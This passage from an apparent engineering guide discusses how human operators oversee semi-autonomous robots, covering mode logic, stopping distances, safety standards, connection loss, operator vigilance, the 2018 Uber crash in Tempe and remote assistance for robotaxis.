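A general measure of disagreement might not reveal the problem. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), which tests blending with users who change their minds partway through a task, measures disagreement as one minus the average cosine of the angle between the two commands, so identical directions score 0 and opposite ones score 2. The two courses around the pole differ by 40 degrees and score only 0.23. Checking each input separately would also miss the collision, so the software has to check the blended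 command against the obstacle and slow or stop the robot if the resulting path is not clear.

Experiments do not show that blending is generally better than switching. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared the two for a telepresence robot that people drove through a virtual forest, and found similar outcomes. Participants in the first experiment only had to drive, which could have hidden a benefit of shared control, so those in the second also looked for animals. Some participants stressed that feeling in control of the robot was important.

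An alternative to averaging is to divide the work between the person and the robot. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), the operator of a two-armed robot identified the target and guided the coarse movements, while the robot performed the steps that needed precision. This arrangement succeeded more often and took less time than direct control, which rarely succeeded because the two arms were hard to coordinate. Fully automatic operation following fixed rules did best, but under calibrated laboratory conditions. Those conditions would not last long on a building site, or in a chemical plant with new scaffolding.

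### Instructions in ordinary language

Some newer systems let the operator type or speak an instruction instead of choosing a level or moving a joystick. Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, describe two robot arms that take apart electric-car batteries. A vision system turns camera pictures into a written list of parts and their positions. Several runs of a language model then propose an order for removing the parts the operator has asked for, and another language model checks the order and format. A conventional program rejects any part that is not on the list. The operator can edit the plan before the arms move and can take control at any time.

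In tests on 200 real scenes with 600 instructions, the planning was reported to produce safe, executable plans reliably and with little effort from the user. The final program can catch an invented screw, but it cannot catch a screw that the vision system missed, or a valid plan for parts the operator did not mean. The operator has to catch those errors during review, which requires seeing the actual battery as well as the written plan.

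According to *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use language models, people often check a model's output before the robot acts on it, and in one case an experimenter approved each sentence before the robot spoke it.

Ordinary language also makes it less clear when control is being transferred. An operator who tells the inspection robot to "carry on to the pump" could mean that it should keep going at its present level of autonomy or start driving by itself. A cautious design would let a spoken instruction set the destination or stop the robot, but require a separate control to raise the level of autonomy.

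### Mode logic for the inspection robot

The mode logic is the set of rules that determine which level is active and what may change it. The inspection robot's levels, from highest to lowest, are Supervised, Direct and Stopped. It uses a restricted form of mixed initiative, in which the robot may lower the level at any time but only the operator may raise it.

| Mode | Who moves the robot | What starts the mode | What ends the mode |
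|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Nobody | The operator presses stop, the protective stop triggers, the robot detects a problem, or a lost connection returns | The operator selects Direct or Supervised and confirms; or the connection fails |
| Direct | The operator steers; the software limits speed and clearance | The operator selects it from Stopped, or moves the joystick during Supervised | The operator selects Supervised and confirms; any cause of a stop; or the connection fails |
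| Supervised | The robot drives while the operator watches | The operator selects it and confirms, with the plain video running | The operator moves the joystick; any cause of a stop; or the connection fails |
| Lost connection | The robot follows a fixed routine | The radio link fails in any mode | The connection returns, which leads only to Stopped |

Raising the autonomy level takes two actions and lowering it takes one, since an accidental increase is usually more dangerous than an accidental decrease. If the operator selects Supervised at the moment the robot detects a problem, the lower level takes effect. When the robot lowers the level itself, it goes to Stopped, even from Supervised, because going to Direct would hand the steering to someone who might not be holding the joystick.

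When the connection is restored, the robot goes to Stopped for a similar reason. The operator may have left the desk during the interruption, the joystick may be off centre, and a worker may have stepped in front of the robot. If the robot went straight back to Supervised, its autonomy level would rise because the radio link recovered, not because the operator decided to raise it.

Other designs do the opposite. Reinmund and colleagues give the example of a disaster-response robot that becomes more autonomous when its connection is poor, so that it can finish its rescue task. *Prompt2Auto* (2025) describes a robot arm that automatically completes the movement it has begun when the remote operator's connection fails. These choices make sense if an unfinished task is the greater danger. The inspection robot can leave a gauge unread, and its safety case relies on a person who cannot intervene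 when the connection fails, so it should not become more autonomous then. The table does not specify whether the robot's fixed routine is only to brake or also to clear an escape route.

The table covers driving where workers may be present. Driving alone in the tank yard would need another mode, which the robot could enter and stay in only while the gate is locked. Each extra mode adds transitions, but the table is small enough that engineers can still formally check every combination of mode and event.

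### Mode confusion

The operator can misjudge which mode is active and therefore who is in control, a mistake engineers call mode confusion. Suppose the inspection robot is in Supervised, but the operator thinks it is in Direct. A worker appears and the operator lets go of the joystick to stop the robot. That would work in Direct, but in Supervised releasing the joystick has no effect and the robot drives on. The opposite mistake, thinking the robot is driving itself when it is waiting for the joystick, is usually less dangerous because the robot stands still.

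The controls can reduce this risk if the same action has a safe effect in every mode. A stop button should stop the robot whichever mode is active, and operators should learn to use it instead of releasing the joystick. Pulling the joystick in Supervised mode should always give the operator control, as it did on the experimental undersea arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

"Mode" can also refer to what a control does. Many robot arms have more movements than a joystick has directions, so the user switches between groups of movements. *LAMS* (2025) uses a language model to make these switches automatically for people using an assistive arm. This saves the user effort, but the same push on the stick may now produce a different movement. If one joystick drives both the inspection robot's wheels and its valve arm, the display must show which will move and who is in control.

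The display should show the mode beside the video, where the operator is already looking. It should take the mode from the robot's report, not from the last button the operator pressed, because a command can get lost or the robot can reject it. Tactile cues can also help. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), the operator holds a handle that gives tactile cues when the robot intervenes, and control returns to the operator when the assistance ends. A cue when the assistance ends matters just as much, because the operator has to start steering again.

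The controller that Chiou and colleagues tested announced each of its switches with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen, but its repeated switching in the real building still left operators confused about what they should do. They recommend that the robot also give its reason for a change. On the inspection robot, the operator would learn more from "Stopped: camera blocked" than from "Stopped". Making fewer automatic changes would also reduce the number of announcements.

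Researchers sometimes need to hide the mode from participants. *SAPS* (2026) tests several ways of combining a person's commands with a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers did not tell participants which method was active, so that expectations would not influence the results. Such a study shows how well a method works, but not whether operators would act differently if they knew the mode, or how often they would be wrong about which mode was active.

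Before control passes to a person, the robot can require a confirmation. It announces the transfer, then releases the steering and reports the new mode only after the operator has taken hold of the joystick and pressed a button. The robot must remain under control until the confirmation arrives. If it keeps driving at one metre per second and the operator takes three seconds to confirm, it travels three metres. The inspection robot avoids this by stopping first, which works only if it can stop safely where it is.

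## Leaving enough time to intervene, and handling a lost connection

An operator controls a robot only if a command can take effect in time to prevent harm. If a robot needs three metres to stop, even a reliable stop button will not help a worker two metres away in its path. The designer has to calculate how long an intervention takes, compare that with the time available before harm occurs, and decide what the robot will do when no command can reach it.

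### How far the robot travels before it stops

When a worker steps in front of the inspection robot, the robot keeps driving at full speed while the picture travels to the control room, the operator reacts and the command travels back. Only then does it brake. Its stopping distance is

d = v · T + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed, T the total delay and b the braking rate. The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes act. Braking from speed v takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives the second term.

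Suppose the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice the worker and decide, the command takes 0.2 seconds, and the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared (all illustrative figures). The total delay is 2.0 seconds, so at the top speed of one metre per second the robot needs

d = 1 × 2.0 + 1² / (2 × 1) = 2.5 metres

A reaction time of 1.5 seconds might suit an operator who is steering and expects trouble. Someone who has watched the robot drive itself for an hour without incident may need much longer. If this supervising operator takes 5 seconds to notice and decide, the total delay is 5.5 seconds and the stopping distance is 6.0 metres. To stop within the original 2.5 metres, the robot has to drive more slowly. Solving the formula for speed gives

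v = −bT + √(b²T² + 2bd) = −5.5 + √(30.25 + 5) ≈ 0.44 metres per second

Switching from joystick control to supervised autonomy reduces the safe speed by more than half, even though only the operator's job changes and the robot, radio and brakes stay the same. Evidence that one metre per second is acceptable on a walkway under joystick control is therefore not enough to justify that speed under supervised autonomy on the same walkway.

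These distances assume that the worker stands still. The robot takes T + v/b seconds to stop, which is 3 seconds with the attentive operator. A worker walking towards it at one metre per second covers another 3 metres in that time, so the two must start at least 5.5 metres apart. With the slower operator they need 12.5 metres, and a walkway with corners and pumps may not give a clear view over that distance.

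### What buys time

The table gives the stopping distance in metres for three ways of stopping the inspection robot. The protective stop, which needs neither the radio nor the operator, is assumed to act after 0.2 seconds.

| What stops the robot | Total delay | At 1 m/s | At 0.5 m/s | At 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who is steering | 2.0 s | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Operator who is supervising | 5.5 s | 6.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
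| Protective stop | 0.2 s | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Lowering the speed reduces both terms of the formula. Better brakes help much less, because doubling the braking rate saves only 0.25 metres at top speed, regardless of who is watching, and the wheels may still slide on an oily floor. Eliminating the radio delay would save half a metre.

An earlier warning can save more. If a marker on the video cuts the supervising operator's reaction from 5 seconds to 1.5, the robot stops 3.5 metres sooner. But the marker would not help if the software had misclassified a worker. A camera fixed above a blind corner gives the operator a longer view without relying on that classification. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes controllers from Fort Robotics that combine information from several sources, so sensors around a workplace can supplement the robot's own. If the inspection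 robot relies on a corner camera and the camera fails, the robot has to slow to a speed that is safe with only its own view.

The protective stop saves the most time because nobody has to notice the hazard, but it covers only what its sensor can detect. A laser scanner near the floor will not detect a load hanging from a crane, so the operator's 6.0 metres still apply to that hazard.

The formula can also be used to check a safety requirement, such as the inspection robot's limit of 0.3 metres per second within two metres of a person. When slowing from 1 to 0.3 metres per second, the robot travels 0.2 metres before it starts braking and about 0.46 metres while braking, so it must begin to react about 2.7 metres from a stationary worker. If the worker is walking towards it at one metre per second, it must begin to react at about 3.6 metres. If the scanner field reached only two metres, the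 robot would break the requirement whenever it approached someone at full speed.

### Stops, switches and limits

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, whereas a protective stop is automatic. The inspection robot needs one emergency stop button at the operator's desk and another on its body. A worker beside the robot may see the danger first, and the button on the body works without the radio.

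Stops also differ in whether and when they cut power to the motors. A category 0 stop cuts it at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down and then cuts it, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. A category 2 stop leaves the power on while a safety function checks that the machine stays still. The inspection robot could use category 2 for brief halts behind a slow-moving worker and category 1 for an emergency. It would also need brakes that engage when it loses power, or it might roll down a ramp.

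*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's technical manual, describes several other devices. A hold-to-run control moves the machine only while someone keeps pressing it. A three-position enabling switch permits movement only while the person holds it in the middle position. The machine stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. People use such a switch when they program a robot arm from inside its working area. The arm may then move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, so that they have time to get out of its way.

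A speed limit protects people only if a separate safety function checks it. OSHA makes this point about robots that slow down as a worker approaches. If the inspection robot's navigation software both chose and checked the speed, one error could let the robot exceed the limit.

Force limits apply when contact happens anyway. The permissible force and pressure depend on the part of the body and on whether the person can move away. OSHA distinguishes a passing knock from contact that traps someone against a fixed object, and advises designers to prevent contact with the face, temples and throat altogether. The inspection robot could pin a worker against a pipe in a narrow walkway, so a speed that is acceptable in the open may be too high there.

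Restarting a robot needs as much care as stopping it. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. To avoid an unexpected restart like this, the inspection robot stays in Stopped after a protective stop, even if the scanner's field has cleared.

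### How engineers grade reliability

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard ISO 13849-1, now in its fourth edition (2023), grades safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level a function needs depends on how probable and how severe the harm would be, according to *Reducing the health and safety risks of machinery* from BSI, the British standards body.

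Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that stop the safety function from working. For level d, heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* gives a probability of between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At the upper end of that range, an inspection robot that runs for 2,000 hours a year would have about one dangerous failure in 500 years, and a company with 500 such robots should expect about one a year. Such a failure injures someone only if the robot needs the stop before anyone finds the fault.

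The figure covers the whole chain from sensor to brakes. Suppose the scanner contributes 3 dangerous failures per ten million hours, the safety controller 1 and the brakes 4. The total of 8 is within the range for level d, but brakes that contributed 7 would raise it to 11, which is outside the range. Level d also requires suitable architecture, software and testing.

The performance level does not show whether the stop comes soon enough. The inspection robot needs 0.7 metres to stop from full speed, so with a scanner field of half a metre it would still hit a stationary worker, even if its protective stop were level e. The performance level also does not cover whether the operator presses the emergency stop button, however reliable the stop is after that.

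*Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), lists what designers must now specify for each safety function. The list includes the event that triggers the function, the time allowed from that event to the safe state, the modes in which the function must be active, what happens when the energy supply fails, and what must be true before a restart. A safe state is one the robot can enter and stay in without causing harm.

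One requirement is that selecting an operating mode counts as a safety function if it switches other safety functions on or off. Suppose the inspection robot's scanner field shrinks in Direct so that the operator can drive up to a valve. The software that determines whether the robot is in Direct then needs its own performance level, because an error there would leave the robot driving itself with the smaller field.

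DGUV also reports a new requirement to minimise people's motivation to defeat safety functions. If a protective stop halts the inspection robot at every pipe bracket, people may be tempted to disable it, so unnecessary stops are a safety problem. The 2023 edition has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence, which is another reason to keep the inspection robot's protective stop separate from the software that recognises workers.

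Designers need to check which edition of a standard a guide relies on. OSHA's chapter still cites the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, which ISO (2025) has since replaced. ISO 13849-1's companion standard on validation is under revision, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, lists a draft. The current standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015), exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce.

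### When the connection fails

A robot has to infer a radio failure from silence, because no message can reach it once the radio has failed. The operator's desk can send a short signal, often called a heartbeat, ten times a second. If the inspection robot receives none for half a second, it brakes. At top speed it travels one metre before stopping, half while it waits and half while it brakes. A three-second limit would prevent many needless stops in a plant full of steel pipes, but would increase the stopping distance to 3.5 metres.

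Stopping when the signal is lost also helps if a stop command never arrives. If the operator presses the button just after the radio fails, the robot still stops when the half second runs out.

A connection can also fail in only one direction. The heartbeat may still reach the robot while the video has frozen on a picture of an empty walkway. Each picture can carry the time it was taken, so that the desk can stop sending the heartbeat when the latest picture is too old. This check also catches a connection that is slowing down. If the video delay grows from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, a robot at top speed travels another metre before it stops, so its approved speed is no longer valid.

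After braking, the inspection robot could wait where it is or drive out of the way. Driving away would free an escape route, but nobody could intervene while it moved, so the protective stop alone would have to control the risk. It is simpler for the robot to stay put and flash a light, with a handle that releases its brakes so that workers can push it aside. On walkways too narrow for people to pass or move a stopped robot, it should drive only with someone walking beside it who can use the button on its body and clear the way.

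### When nobody answers

The operator may faint or leave the room while the radio is still working. A heartbeat signal from the desk shows only that the desk is working. The robot can prompt the operator to press a button from time to time, but if it does so once a minute, it can travel almost 60 metres at top speed before it detects that nobody is responding.

An enabling switch that the operator holds throughout supervised driving detects at once if the operator lets go or clenches. Holding it is tiring, however, which gives people a reason to tape it in place. The switch also does not show that the operator is looking at the screen. For the inspection robot, a reasonable compromise is to require the held switch on shared walkways, where an absent operator matters most, and let the operator release it while the robot stands still to read a gauge.

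If the operator lets go, the robot stops and calls a second person. That person should see why the robot stopped and what is around it before choosing a mode, because they have not been watching the round.

### Robots that cannot simply stop

Braking works for the inspection robot because it stands on four wheels and usually has nobody attached to it. For other robots, the designer has to find a different safe state and a way to reach it.

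Regulations often recommend emergency stops, but *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* points out that these could harm a person who is halfway into a jacket or relying on the robot for balance. A robot that is holding a sleeve should probably let its arms yield and release the cloth so that the person can pull free, but one that is supporting someone's weight should hold firm until they can sit down or another person takes over. A robot that does both jobs must be able to detect which one it is doing when a fault occurs.

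A hovering drone falls if its motors stop. A two-kilogram drone that drops from 30 metres hits the ground with nearly 600 joules, ignoring air resistance, compared with 50 joules for the inspection robot at top speed. Hovering gives the connection time to return, but it is safe only while the battery lasts. The designer has to choose landing places before the flight and reserve enough charge to reach one. Flying home is a poor choice if the way back crosses a crowd or the drone can't determine its position.

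Humanoid robots pose a similar problem on the ground. In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing reportedly lost its remote connection during a demonstration. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that it toppled onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while staff struggled to restrain it and switch it off. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction rather than to the robot acting independently. Both reports rely on videos circulating online, so the cause remains uncertain. The staff had no quick way to stop the limbs. Cutting power to a standing humanoid can make it fall, but this one was already on the floor, so cutting the power would probably have been safest.

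Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that a category 0 stop can make matters worse for a walking humanoid because, without power, the robot can neither catch itself nor lower itself under control. Mint describes a two-legged robot from the German company Neura Robotics that weighs about 80 kilograms (176 pounds). If its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres (an illustrative figure), the fall would release about 630 joules.

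*Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, describes how the company first added a safety controller outside its humanoid robot, Digit. When communication failed, Digit fell, so the safety measure had created a new hazard. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt if it loses communication. Agility still judged this insufficient to protect people nearby and kept its deployed robots behind barriers. It intends its next model to work without barriers, at a safe distance from people.

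Other makers are trying different solutions. Neura's founder told Mint that its robot first tries to regain its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself "like an imploding building". Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics in a low wheeled base instead of using legs. On flat floors, the wheeled base is easier to defend because it removes the hazard, whereas a controlled collapse has to work on a robot that is already faulty.

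In the Machine Design article, Nathan Bivans, technology chief of the safety-system vendor Fort Robotics, argues for several levels of response, such as slowing down, changing route or pausing, chosen according to the robot's surroundings and stability. A balancing robot needs more than an off switch, but a safety system that has to interpret the scene brings back some of the recognition errors that a simple protective stop avoids. It would make sense to use scene interpretation only for the milder responses and give the robot one simple, well-tested way to get down to the floor. The stopping calculation should include the time the robot takes to get down.

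Existing standards leave a gap here. In a proposal for new work, BSI noted that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that the standard for personal care robots does not cover industrial settings. ISO is now developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries aim to publish the standard around May 2028. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, at which ISO's members comment on the text. A separate standard, described in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), tests how well legged service robots move on stairs, slopes and obstacles, but not what happens when they lose power.

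The draft standard that ISO describes applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid performing for conference visitors. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. That exclusion would not apply to a robot that an operator sometimes steers and sometimes supervises, because the operator is not always in sole control. The draft also leaves out hazards from corrosive or potentially explosive surroundings, so the makers of a legged inspection robot for a chemical plant would need further evidence for those.

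## How reliably people notice and intervene

The stopping distances for the inspection robot assume that the operator notices the danger within 1.5 or 5 seconds, but sometimes an operator does not notice it at all. The chance that the operator fails to stop a dangerous action in time, called the miss probability, depends on both the operator's diligence and the design of the job, which can make a miss much more likely.

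### What watching does to people

People are bad at watching for rare events, and they become less likely to notice them the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. An operator who steers the inspection robot by joystick has something to do every second, while one who supervises it may wait weeks for a mistake that needs a response.

Operators also tend to watch a robot less closely as it proves reliable, which is known as automation complacency. If a robot has completed 200 rounds without trouble, an operator who looks away on the next one will almost certainly see no harm come of it, and learns that watching is unnecessary. As a result, more dangerous mistakes can get through even when the software improves. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot makes ten dangerous mistakes a year and the operator misses one in ten, so one gets through. If an improved robot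 makes four but the operator now misses three in ten, an average of 1.2 get through.

Operators can also lose situation awareness while watching the screen. Someone who has not been choosing the route may see a clear walkway and not realise that the next turn leads under a crane.

Researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared higher and lower degrees of automation, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. With more automation, performance tended to be better while the automation worked (0.51) but worse when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29), although four of the 11 experiments that measured it found no effect and two found an improvement.

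The trade-off was sharpest where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The inspection robot would cross it if its software not only reported a probable leak at pump 4 but also decided to close the valve. People who choose the action themselves seem to stay familiar enough with the situation to take over.

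Li, Wickens and colleagues studied the question with a simulated robot arm, both in routine work and when something went wrong. In the pooled data, an experiment by the same team showed one of the clearest gains in routine performance and the clearest loss of situation awareness.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a similar result for pilots. It compared manual control with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial than under full automation.

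These experiments are better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size. Most of the 18 used students, and the pooling recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than a robot that drives steadily towards a worker it has misclassified. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings from earlier studies of partly automated cars, some of which reported many more glances away from the road. A designer can reasonably use this research to choose between allocations, but not to estimate the probability that a person will miss a failure.

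### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second), with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise it and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

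| Time before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 s | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Reclassified her as a bicycle, first stationary and then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
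| 1.5 s | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognised that a collision was imminent and held back its braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Handed over control at 39 miles per hour | Turned the steering wheel |

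The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software failed to predict her path because it discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the classification. As she walked steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified and tracked her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

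The operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip, according to her phone records. The inward-facing camera showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

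The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the death. The pedestrian was about 107 metres ahead when the radar detected her, and there was a clear line of sight. At the braking rate the police calculated for that road (0.92 times the acceleration of gravity), the car needed about 22 metres to stop. That left a little over four seconds to notice her and start braking, less than the five seconds allowed for the inspection robot's supervising operator. By the time the Uber operator looked up, even instant full braking would not quite have stopped the car before it reached her.

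### How she became the last safeguard

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. With automatic braking, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track and also found that a standard car would stop in time or slow down considerably.

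Uber's replacement did less. When it detected an emergency, it waited a second before braking, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. It gave the operator no alert when the wait began. If the software's maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, it did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. Removing the wait alone would not have changed much in Tempe. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. In the 1.2 seconds that remained, this would have reduced the speed by only about

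½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second

or 8 miles per hour. Everything therefore depended on the operator during the four seconds before that, when the software had detected an object but did not recognise a danger and had no reason to warn her.

A few months earlier, the car would have carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a simpler tablet. This change let Uber run more cars, but the NTSB found that it also increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of protection.

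The company also had evidence that operators' attention was a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found that 18 operators had broken its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Regular reviews of the camera footage could have caught such lapses, but managers seldom watched it unless somebody had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

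### One person and many robots

Once a robot drives well by itself, its owner has a reason to assign several robots to one operator. The acceptable number depends on whether the robots signal when they need help or the operator has to notice.

Suppose each inspection robot runs for 30 minutes on average before it stops and asks a question, and each answer takes two minutes on average. If N robots share one operator and the timing is random, the fraction of time the operator is busy is

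B = 1 − 1 / Σ [N! / (N − n)!] · (2/30)ⁿ, summed from n = 0 to N

Each robot goes through a cycle of running for 30 minutes, waiting w minutes and getting help for two. The operator answers B/2 robots per minute, which must equal N/(32 + w), so

w = 2N/B − 32

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.7% | 0.6 minutes |
| 10 | 59.0% | 1.9 minutes |
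| 15 | 82.0% | 4.6 minutes |
| 20 | 95.4% | 9.9 minutes |

Doubling the fleet from 10 to 20 robots makes the average wait about five times as long. Some robots wait much longer than average, and a gas leak or a power cut may make them all request help at once. The queue is mainly a nuisance if every robot is standing in a safe place. If one has stopped in an escape route, its request has to go to the front.

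An operator who supervises ten robots by watching each video feed in turn for two seconds leaves every robot unwatched for 18 seconds at a time. At top speed, a robot travels 18 metres in that time. The inspection robot's safety case relies on the operator to catch recognition errors on shared walkways, so each robot moving there needs its own operator.

### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

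Robotaxi companies mostly use remote staff to answer questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. Each agent covers roughly 34 rides an hour, so agents have less than two minutes per ride on average.

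According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo's remote assistance workers are based in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They advise the vehicles but do not steer them. Only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator who has been critical of the self-driving vehicle industry, asked seven companies for details about their remote operators. His office complained at the time that many companies had not disclosed how many vehicles each operator was responsible for (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, contains their replies. All seven refused to reveal how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how busy the staff are. Tesla's remote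 staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. Among the companies that gave figures, average one-way communication delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500.

The companies argue that their vehicles can stay safe without a prompt answer. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck that received no reply would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. On this account, the remote person helps the truck continue its journey but does not guard against its driving errors. It may then be acceptable for each person to cover many vehicles, but the companies cannot also cite those staff as a reason to accept weaker evidence about the driving software.

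Remote advice can introduce errors. All the companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. The office's report cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

### Trusting a robot at home

Home users have no shift supervisor, and they may judge a robot's competence by its social behaviour. Catherine Menon and Patrick Holthaus of the University of Hertfordshire use the term "social credibility" for how closely a robot follows the social norms of its surroundings. A robot loses credibility if it interrupts conversations or follows someone into the bathroom. Their paper *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?* argues that the user may then ignore the robot or switch it off, and so could miss a warning that the oven is still on.

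The Hertfordshire team tested part of this idea with 30 people, as described in the University of York's *Assuring safety and social credibility*. Participants sat at a table and solved sudoku and similar puzzles under time pressure. A robot interrupted them to report hazards, and they could choose whether to respond. The robot behaved in a socially credible way with some participants and was made to break social norms with others. The researchers watched through cameras and smart sensors and gave the participants a questionnaire afterwards. People tended to believe the socially credible robot more readily and felt less need to check its warnings against their own experience.

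This study was preliminary, and the researchers did not expect statistically significant differences. A later guidance page from the University of York still describes the link between social credibility and safety as "demonstrated", which is too strong. A short session of puzzles also reveals little about someone who has lived with a robot for a year.

If the trend is real, it improves safety when the robot correctly warns about the oven. But when the user is supposed to catch the robot's mistakes, a polite robot that announces the wrong medicine could be more dangerous than a rude one. Menon and Holthaus recognise the danger of over-trust, but expect a credible robot to reduce it by making its abilities clear. A care robot could do so by showing the name on the medicine packet and asking the user to read it, so that the user checks the medicine rather than trusting the robot because it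 is polite.

### Countermeasures

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the failures of oversight, but did not measure how many misses they prevented. A gaze camera would readily have detected a 26-second look at the console, but it cannot detect when an operator who is looking at the road is thinking about something else. The inspection robot could use such a camera to slow down whenever its operator looks away, which is safer than only reporting the lapse later.

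Giving the operator a task may help if it requires the same attention as monitoring the system. The pilots in the weapon-release experiment did better when they kept the final decision, and the 18 pooled experiments also support this. Uber's operators had a task too, but tagging events on a tablet took their eyes off the road. The inspection robot's operator could instead choose which side to pass each obstacle on, or steer one planned stretch of every round.

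The evidence for practising takeovers is weaker than its popularity might suggest. Uber's three-week course included emergency driving on a closed track, with motorised dummies as pedestrians. The operator in Tempe had completed her training, and the NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors. Practice can teach people how to respond once they notice a hazard, but that doesn't help someone who misses the hazard because they are watching television. Exposing trainees to unexpected failures of the automation might do more to correct overreliance. Earlier research suggests that such training affects how people work with automation, but none of the 18 pooled experiments used it.

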